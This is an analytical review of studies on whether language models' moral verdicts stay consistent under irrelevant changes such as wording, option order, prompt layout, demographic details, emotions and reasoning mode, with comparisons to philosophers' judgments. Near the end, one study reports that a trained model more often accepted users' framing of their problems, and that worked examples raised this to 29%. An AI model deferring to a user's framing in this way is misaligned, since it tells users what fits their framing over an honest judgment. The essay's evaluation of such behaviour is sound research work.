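The six persuasive remarks in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment were each about a sentence long. Three were meant to make the narrator look guilty and three to make the narrator look innocent.

| Added remark | Intended effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator feels in the wrong | More blame | 10.5% |
| Other people say the narrator was wrong | More blame | 11.6% |
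| The narrator has done this before | More blame | 12.1% |
| The narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | Less blame | 11.0% |
| Other people say the narrator was right | Less blame | 9.1% |
| The other party has done this before | Less blame | 10.6% |

The first three remarks raised blame, as intended. Reports that other people blamed the narrator had the strongest effect, raising blame by 4.3 percentage points. The three remarks meant to reduce blame were less successful. Mentioning the other party's past behaviour helped the narrator most, but a flat claim of innocence raised blame by 1.9 points. Across these three remarks, 1,404 verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 changed the other way.

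In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally said no one was at fault. Gemini then replaced his closing question about whether he was the asshole with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic". His behaviour was the same in both versions, but the new ending removed a sign of self-doubt, and a person might think worse of someone who sees no need to reconsider.

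These remarks are probably relevant to the moral judgment. A history of similar behaviour is evidence about whether an outburst was an accident, and friends who know both parties may have noticed something that the narrator left out. The experiment shows that models don't simply side with whoever is speaking. But it can't distinguish a reasonable response to new evidence from susceptibility to certain kinds of rhetoric, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge.

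### Changing only how the verdict is collected

It is much harder to argue that the layout of the instructions is morally relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions for 1,200 of their texts. Normally, a model gave its verdict and then explained it. In one alternative, it gave the explanation first. In another, they moved the instructions into the system message, which is the text a developer supplies before the user's message. In a third, they gave the model the dilemma with no instructions, and another model sorted its free-text reply into one of the five verdicts.

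On the 100 unaltered posts in this sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, moving the instructions changed 22.5%, and giving no instructions changed 55.0%. Verdicts matched across three protocols in only 35.7% of the combinations of model and text, though that figure appears to include free-text replies. Among the three protocols with fixed answer labels, the models gave the same verdict every time in 59% to 68% of cases.

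Moving the instructions is the cleanest of these tests because it gives the model no new evidence or extra time to think. It changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7's. Having a model explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict, by contrast, could improve its judgment, so a different verdict might be a better one.

When models replied in free text without instructions, they often gave advice and blamed nobody, and the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. But part of this apparent change comes from the model that sorted the replies, which classified too many as giving no verdict. In a validation sample, it put 40% of replies in that category, compared with 15% to 19% for human raters.

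Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they tested the two kinds of change on different mixtures of cases. The 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four verdicts, so in half of them GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts were the most likely to change throughout the study. In the full set of posts, more than half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable. The flip rates of about 22% in the first group and 24.3% in the second therefore can't be compared directly.

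### Race, gender and age

Experimenters can use laws against discrimination as a list of attributes that usually should not affect a decision. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, tested nine models on four dilemmas based on such attributes. In two, the model chooses whom to help, by giving someone a ride on a snowy night or the last place in a rescue boat. In the other two, it chooses whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a sinking balloon or steering a car with failed brakes. The prompt distinguishes the people only by one attribute, such as "Masculine, Feminine, Androgynous", or by two.

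The study used 7 categories of attribute and the 21 possible pairs of them. It collected 50 answers for each category and each pair in each of the 4 dilemmas, giving 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in all. The models tended to favour people described as "Black", "Good-looking", "Modest" (in dress) and "Disabled", and to disfavour those described as "Yellow", "Unpleasant-looking" and "Luxury". Open-source models favoured "African", "Black", "Disabled" and "Androgynous" more strongly than closed models did. In the balloon dilemma, models mostly chose to throw out the 70-year-old or the person in luxury clothes. In the car dilemma, they mostly chose to hit the 8-year-old or the modestly dressed person.

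That last reversal may be due to the order in which the prompts named the options. Xu and colleagues list the ages as 8, 35, 70 and the styles of dress as modest, stylish, luxury, and they say they did not vary their prompts. If the prompts followed the order of these lists, the models chose to throw the last-named candidate out of the balloon and to hit the first-named candidate with the car. "Black" and "Good-looking" also come first in their lists, while "Yellow" and "Unpleasant-looking" come last. Option order could therefore account for some of the apparent preferences, but not for the preference for "Disabled", which comes second in a list of two.

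The prompts also give a model no other basis for its choice. Anyone forced to choose between a masculine, a feminine and an androgynous stranger must either pick one for no good reason or refuse. Xu and colleagues recorded refusals and similar replies as a separate measure. Some of the attributes, however, are relevant. For example, rescuing a disabled swimmer first is easy to defend, since that person may be less able to stay afloat.

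Matched pairs can show whether an attribute affects a model's judgment without asking the model about that attribute alone. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a big raise because I bring in lots of clients". They wrote 26 variants of each, changing the grammatical person, number or gender of the subject, and asked nine models whether each sentence was fair. All nine rated sentences about "he", "she" or "they" as fair more often than sentences about "you". For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap was 36 percentage points. Most models also rated sentences about non-binary subjects as fair more often than sentences about men, by 10 points for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama 3.1 8B.

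The gap between "you" and "she" is hard to justify, because the reason for the raise is the same. The gender result is less clear, because Fernandes and colleagues marked some subjects with phrases such as "as a man" or "a non-binary person". "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as though being a man is part of the reason, which would be unfair. The non-binary versions always include such a phrase, but "he" and "she" don't need one in the third person singular, so some of the difference may come from the phrase rather than from a preference between genders.

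### Adding an emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to short first-person descriptions of an act. In one example, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the original and both altered versions on a scale from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). The main set contained 4,678 situations on which people's moral views differ.

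A second set contained 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four with the same opening. Two claims in each group were reasonable and two were not. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when adding an emotion made the unreasonable pair score higher on average than the reasonable pair.

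| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

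The changes in rating come from the main set and the reversals from the second set. Saim and Jiang describe the largest figure as a reversal of up to 20% of binary judgments, but it applies to one small model and counts groups of claims rather than single verdicts. Larger models generally changed their judgments less, both overall and within the Llama family. The 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash is small enough that ordinary variation between runs might explain much of it.

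Some emotions did not have the expected effect. Remorse made acts more acceptable, although it is unpleasant, and relief made them less so. Both effects make sense if the emotion is a clue about the act, since remorse suggests that the person recognises a wrong, and relief may suggest that they expected trouble. Some of the altered sentences began with "Out of" followed by the emotion, which turns the feeling into a motive, and many people think an act done out of anger should be judged differently from one done out of compassion. The emotion is more clearly irrelevant in the second set, since feeling joyful doesn't make someone who cheated more deserving of dinner. A reversal there is therefore a clearer failure than a one-point change in the rating of the puppy buyer.

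Saim and Jiang also report that people don't show the same pattern, but only four people took part, each rating 100 situations. Their average rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one. For negative emotions, one person's average fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85, so four people are far too few to show how people in general respond. The better-known experiments on disgust, which have a poor replication record, don't provide a comparison either, because they tried to make the judge feel disgusted, whereas here the emotion belongs to the person being judged.

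## Whether many separate choices fit one ranking

The tests so far have compared two versions of one question. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) expresses as a formula the requirement that the order of the options should not change a model's choice. If M(*x*, *y*) is the action a model chooses when *x* comes before *y*, then M(*x*, *y*) should equal M(*y*, *x*). Twelve models averaged 84.8% consistency on scenarios with an obvious answer and 60.7% on ambiguous ones. The scores also depended on the method. Llama 2 13B's score on the ambiguous scenarios differed by almost 80 points depending on whether the researchers swapped only the option letters or the letters and texts together.

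A model's choices could meet this requirement on every pair of actions and still not fit a single ranking of which actions are worse. A researcher has to examine many choices together to test whether they fit one.

### Why a ranking needs transitivity

Circular judgments violate transitivity. Suppose a model judges that a professor who marks down a student he dislikes acts worse than a boy who sets traps for stray cats, that the boy acts worse than a man who won't let his wife leave home, and that the man acts worse than the professor. If each act had a wrongness score, the professor's would have to be both higher and lower than the man's, so the model can't have reached all three answers by comparing the acts on a single scale.

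With three acts, there are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles like this one. With seven acts, there are 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible sets of answers, of which 5,040 (0.24%) fit a ranking. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would therefore almost never produce a ranking.

One way to measure a judge's inconsistency is to count the cycles. If *T* is the number of triples that form a cycle and *T*max is the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

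ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied this measure to three small open models that compared people two at a time for housing or emergency care. They also checked whether a second run, with a fresh sample of pairs, gave a similar ranking. Llama 3 8B had the best coefficient on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four, but the worst coefficient on three. Answers can be free of cycles without giving a stable ranking, as they would be if a program drew a random ranking on each run and answered from it.

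The number of cycles can be a misleading measure of how far a judge's choices are from a single ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a judge who compares the numbers 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one three-number cycle. If it is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100. In both cases, changing one answer would produce a perfect ranking.

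### When the answers are probabilities

Models and people don't always answer the same question the same way, so a test of transitivity has to allow for variation. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who lets his advisor choose between two meeting places at a time. She always picks the place nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive on each day, but her choices over all three days look like a cycle. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

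*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests. In each, P(A over B) is the probability that the judge calls A worse than B.

The weak utility model requires a single order that the judge follows at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model requires a single order that the judge follows at least nine times in ten on every pair. The general random utility model allows a mixture of orders. The judge draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and answers according to it, so P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. For any three acts, a mixture must satisfy

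P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose that P(A over B) = 0.9, P(B over C) = 0.9 and P(A over C) = 0.6. The judge's choices match the order A, B, C at least half the time on every pair, so they pass the weak test. But no mixture of rankings fits them. B would have to be above A in 10% of the rankings drawn, and C above B in 10%. At least 80% of the rankings would then run A, B, C, which would put A above C at least 80% of the time, not 60%. The formula also rules out a mixture, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

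| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | One order, half the time | One order, nine times in ten | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row is the advisor. The third row shows that even a nearly unanimous judge can fail the mixture test, because someone who always ranks A above B and B above C must always rank A above C. With seven acts, satisfying the inequality is necessary but not sufficient to pass the test, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer check whether any weighting of all 5,040 rankings would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

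### Five models and seven moral principles

Each vignette describes, in one sentence, a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers grouped the vignettes into six blocks, from most to least severe according to human ratings, with one vignette per principle in each block. A model saw two vignettes from the same block, numbered 1 and 2, and had to reply with the number of the morally worse one. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need repeated runs. With six blocks and two orders, this gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model, one probability per pair.

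| Model | One order, half the time | One order, nine times in ten | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed the weak test, far more than coin tosses would produce. In the full list of results, 15 of the 24 sets that failed contain only one cycle among their 35 triples, so changing one answer would have restored a ranking. The test also makes no allowance for near-ties, so a probability of 49% instead of 51% can complete a cycle. The low score on the strict test isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge who finds two acts about equally bad has no reason to choose the same one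 nine times in ten.

Some cycles did not come from how the vignettes were presented. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced a cycle from the same three vignettes in both orders. In one vignette, a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech. In another, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and in the third, a former general says he would never buy an American product.

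### What happens when the pairs are reversed

Each of the five models judged six blocks in two presentation orders, giving 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented a ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three blocks, though one of those results was the cycle just described. DeepSeek did so for one block and the other three models for none.

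Some rankings almost completely reversed. In the fifth block, Gemini's ranking from worst to least bad was physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. When the vignettes in each pair swapped places, the ranking became loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care. For 20 of the 21 pairs, Gemini must have favoured the same number both times, even though that number now stood for the other vignette. Both rankings passed the weak test.

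A transitive set of answers therefore doesn't show that the content of the vignettes determined them. Suppose a model always answers "1" when asked which of two vignettes is worse. If the researcher prints the pairs as A–B, B–C and A–C, the model's answers rank A worst, then B, then C. If the researcher reverses the order within each pair, they rank C worst, then B, then A. Both rankings are perfectly transitive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found high transitivity alongside strong position bias in choices between financial portfolios. All the models it tested scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on transitivity, but Gemma 4 scored zero on a test of whether it treated identical portfolios alike.

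### How pooling can create a ranking

Researchers often combine a model's answers across many questions before looking for a pattern, which can produce order that none of the separate sets contained. Suppose a model judges the same three principles in two sets of vignettes:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80% | 80% | 20% | Cycle |
| Second set | 20% | 20% | 80% | Opposite cycle |
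| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | Indifference |

Each set fails all three tests, but the average, a three-way tie, passes both the weak test and the mixture test. If every figure in the two sets were five percentage points higher, each set would still be a cycle, but the averages would be 55%, 55% and 55%, and the model would appear to rank A above B above C. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

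When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, but none passed the strict test. Those four all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Gemini's pooled answers passed the mixture test although none of its separate sets did. Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings matched none of the models' separate rankings. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their own list shows that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

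Averaging sets of answers can also produce a cycle even when each set fits a ranking. If one set has probabilities of 90% for choosing A over B, 60% for B over C, and 90% for A over C, it fits the order A, B, C. If another has 20%, 90% and 0% for the same choices, it fits the order B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle in which A is usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Llama 4's pooled answers contained 11 cycles, although four of its separate sets had fitted a ranking. The mixture test doesn't have this problem, because an average of two mixtures is also a mixture.

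A common way of measuring a model's values can't detect cycles. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), for example, calculates how often each of four values wins against the others in everyday dilemmas and gives each value an overall score. Scores can always be sorted (apart from ties), so this method produces a ranking even when the choices behind it are circular.

Pooling is sometimes reasonable, though. Averaging the two presentations of one pair is ordinary counterbalancing, and Huang used it to separate a model's stance from its response-form bias. Averaging across blocks is harder to justify, because the vignettes differ and a sensible judge might rank the principles differently in each block. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their result doesn't show which kind of averaging made the answers look orderly. Averaging only the two presentations within each block, then testing each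 block separately, would show this. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so other researchers could run this test without querying the models again.

Two earlier studies look more favourable partly because they combined the answers from both presentation orders before testing for cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found that Llama 2 and 3 mostly made transitive choices between gambles. These results can describe a model's underlying preferences without predicting what it will tell a user, who sees the options in only one order.

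### What the pooled ranking may be measuring

Even a stable ranking of these vignettes might not be a ranking of moral principles. The vignettes in a block differ in severity by up to about one point on a five-point scale, and people rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation in every block. In the fourth block, a woman swerves to run over a squirrel (rated 3.2), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team (rated 1.9). A judge could choose running over the squirrel as the worse act without having any view about care and loyalty in general.

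The average human ratings of each principle's six vignettes are 3.15 for physical care, 3.13 for sanctity, 3.00 for emotional care, 2.97 for fairness, 2.65 for liberty, 2.50 for authority and 2.10 for loyalty. This order matches the pooled ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. The models may have been ranking the acts by severity and giving extra weight to controlling behaviour, such as a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved. This problem doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, because they check only whether some ranking of the vignettes exists, whatever it is based on.

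Reading preferences from the probabilities of a model's first token has other limits. The method treats those probabilities as the model's preference, and it required models that reveal them, which excluded Anthropic's Claude. The researchers also had to switch reasoning off. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models which reason before answering comply better with the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Its questions were not moral vignettes, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models tested with reasoning off would produce as many cycles with it on. Wasson and colleagues regard this as an open question.

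### How people compare

Wasson and colleagues adapted their design from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study of 28 people. Every participant's choices passed both the weak test and the mixture test. The choices did poorly on the test that allowed few errors, so people, too, seem to have moral rankings that they don't follow rigidly.

All 28 people passed both tests, as did 36 of the 60 sets of model answers, but these two results should not be compared directly. The human probabilities are estimated from repeated choices, so the statistical test has to allow for sampling error and tolerates a slight violation, whereas the models' probabilities are exact and even a slight violation counts as a failure. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of pooling answers. It is therefore fairer to compare the people with the models' pooled answers, where four of the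 five models passed the same two tests. Most of the people also ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as those four models did.

Economists also test whether choices fit stable preferences by varying the available options and looking for contradictions between the choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied this test to 39 older models. Each model answered five moral questions together, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, by choosing from a list of 100 combinations of answers. It did this 161 times, with a different list each time. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated judges who chose at random from the same lists. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so some probably did have fairly stable preferences, but most didn't clearly beat random choice. The test is harsh, because a list may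 leave out the combination a model would prefer and so force even a consistent model into an apparent contradiction.

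## Whether expertise, delay or reasoning makes verdicts steadier

Many of the inconsistent verdicts described so far were quick answers from volunteers reading a short story or from models with reasoning switched off. A more careful judge might be more consistent. Being more careful could mean more training or more time for a person, and usually means writing out reasoning before giving a verdict for a model.

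### The expertise defence

The expertise defence applies this hope to philosophers. Its proponents argue that experiments on ordinary people do not discredit philosophers' use of cases, because trained philosophers are unlikely to be swayed by order, wording and other irrelevant factors. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes the usual analogy with physics, in which ordinary people's mistakes give us no reason to doubt physicists.

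Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes a stronger version of the defence, the "master model", from a weaker one, the "immunity model". On the master model, philosophers are far better than other people at judging cases, much as a chess master rated 2400 is far better than an average club player and loses to one less than 1% of the time. On the immunity model, philosophers use the same concepts as everyone else but are less easily distracted. The immunity model is easier to test because researchers can measure how far each group's verdicts shift without knowing which verdict is right.

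Horvath doubts that philosophers could have acquired either kind of expertise. Chess players get quick and reliable feedback on thousands of positions, whereas philosophers rarely learn that the order of two cases influenced them. Training may still change their verdicts. In Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), researchers who studied philosophy students suggest that the students mostly adopted the verdicts their teachers endorsed. Students who know the standard verdict on a famous case may still be misled by the description of a new one.

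### Philosophers with time to think

In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the expertise defence under several conditions that might favour it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had a PhD, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar. Participants then answered the disease and nuclear meltdown problems.

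The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a reflection condition. They asked this half to consider arguments for and against the action, and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". The question appeared after a 15-second delay, and participants could then take as long as they liked. The reflection group typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, and the other half spent 49.

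Order affected all three trolley cases. The ratings below combine all participants and run from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The share of participants who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the share rose from 46% to 70%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable sign that order mattered less to philosophers or to people in the reflection condition. Reflection made people less likely to give the two cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54%), but order still influenced them.

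Wording had an even larger effect. On the first disaster problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved, a gap of 47 percentage points. For the other academics, the gap was 40 points (83% and 43%), and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these answers may be rational if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect in the second problem, but people's second choices moved towards those usually made under the first problem's wording.

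Specialised knowledge didn't help either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was reliably steadier. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. This comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many the researchers made, so it is too weak to show that specialists are less steady.

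The study was large enough that the researchers would very probably have noticed if order had no effect on philosophers, though they could have missed a modest advantage. Order changed the odds of equal ratings by a factor of about 2.6 overall. The study's power calculation, converted to odds, gives a 95% chance of detecting a difference between philosophers and others if that factor were 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other.

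In their 2012 study, the order of the cases had influenced whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, but this result did not reappear. This time, 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The new questionnaire used different cases, and too few philosophers took the version closest to the old one for a proper comparison. The effect of order on verdicts is therefore much better supported than its effect on the principles philosophers endorse.

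Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the standard methods of ethics against findings like these, and argued in earlier work that finding out someone's considered judgment requires a dialogue in which a philosopher varies the examples and draws out their implications. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, respond that the more demanding the definition of reflection, the less likely philosophers' own judgments are to meet it. They tried a forced delay, payment, a request for reasons and a task meant to encourage analytic thinking. None of these changed people's verdicts, but the cases were about knowledge and reference, not morality.

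### Where philosophers did better

Order and gain-loss wording are two of many possible influences. Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, tested five framing effects on expert ethicists and laypeople. They randomly assigned people to versions expected to raise or lower their agreement with a moral claim. The table combines the results they reported on Daily Nous. "Weak" marks an effect that was statistically significant only on a more lenient, one-sided test.

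| Scenario | What changed | Laypeople | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the people saved or the person killed | Clear effect | No significant effect |
| Prospect | Gain or loss wording, as in the disease case | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Accounting | How people mentally group costs and benefits | Weak effect | Weak effect |
| Decoy | Whether there is an extra option that should not matter | Weak effect | Weak effect |
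| Perspective | Whether the case is about you or someone else | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The ethicists were less biased than laypeople in Focus and Prospect, and about equally biased in the other three. Their average bias across all five was smaller, but not significantly. In a reply under the Daily Nous post, the researchers acknowledged that the advantage in Focus would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once. The advantage in Prospect would, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage with very similar problems.

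In other studies Horvath reviews, the results again vary with the test. Professional philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople about whether to enter a machine that gives a lifetime of pleasant illusions, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers. When researchers added four intermediate options to Push, ethicists' judgments of the original options changed significantly, while laypeople's did not. Nobody seems able to predict without an experiment which irrelevant factors will affect philosophers' judgments.

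### The same model with thinking on and off

Unlike a person, a model can judge the same vignette with and without deliberation and have no memory of the other attempt. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tests five models this way on 100 scenarios, with three runs in each mode. Each model's weights stayed the same and only the provider's reasoning setting changed, though Gemini's "instant" mode still allowed minimal thinking. A changed verdict in the table means that the majority verdict of the three runs differed between modes.

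| Model | Average reasoning tokens in thinking mode | Verdicts changed | Stated ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In each mode, a model's three runs disagreed on at most 7 scenarios. Chance alone should then change no more than about five majority verdicts per model, so thinking probably changed some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts. For all five models, the stated ethical theory changed more often than the verdict.

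The study also tested whether thinking made verdicts steadier, using ten pairs of paraphrases and ten sets of three scenarios that differed in a demographic detail such as race or age. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten paraphrase pairs with thinking on and off, but Claude and DeepSeek each dropped from ten to nine with it on. Thinking helped with the demographic sets, where the number with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for the other two models. This is promising, but it amounts to only four fewer conflicts across the five models.

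Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer to each other on hard cases. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. However, four of the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous became split. Some of both changes would happen even if thinking had no effect, because cases selected for disagreement tend to show less of it when measured again, and agreement on unanimous cases can only stay the same or fall. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement between the models barely changed.

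Other comparisons give mixed results. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* found reasoning models' trolley verdicts more decisive and less dependent on wording, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva found four reasoning models no steadier when the instructions changed. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), switching on reasoning raised Qwen's share of "yes" answers to moral dilemmas from 59% to 66% without bringing its answers closer to human majority votes. The rise could reflect a change in moral stance or a stronger bias towards the word "yes". *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories did not significantly shift the decisions of two reasoning models, but other models were similarly resistant in the study's main experiment, so reasoning may not be the reason.

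### Thinking for longer

If deliberation reduces bias, more of it should presumably reduce bias further. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 vignettes about management decisions, each in two matched versions, covering six biases, including framing. Kraishan measured each bias as the distance between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale, so 0 means no difference and 1 means a move from one end of the scale to the other.

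Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning counterparts, limiting the reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The reasoning models' average bias was 0.03 higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Bias also did not reliably fall with more reasoning.

The amount of thinking varied less than those limits did. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens under the lowest limit and 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all three, and the other two models often exceeded the lowest limit. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of several thousand extra tokens. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising. This reduced anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, in all five vignettes where it was tested, but with so few vignettes the result narrowly missed statistical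 significance.

### Steadier on one test, easier to lead on another

Philosophers lack feedback on their judgments, but developers can give a model as much as they like. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 4, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it preferred. The researchers tested it on other material before and after the training, with reasoning switched on both times.

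| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The option-order effect fell by more than half, but the model accepted the user's framing somewhat more often. This increase also appeared when a larger model scored the same replies. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt changed both measures more, lowering the option-order effect to 2.1% and raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. A developer who measured only option-order effects would have counted both methods as successes.

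Even the gain on option order, which made the model's verdicts on dilemmas steadier, did not carry over to comparing arguments. When the model was asked which of two arguments was better, its preference depended on their order in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

### Where the comparison with human reflection fails

A forced delay gives a person time to think, but a model can use the time only if it produces text. It generates that text from the prompt, including any misleading wording, so its reasoning can either correct the frame's influence or repeat the frame and build an argument on it.

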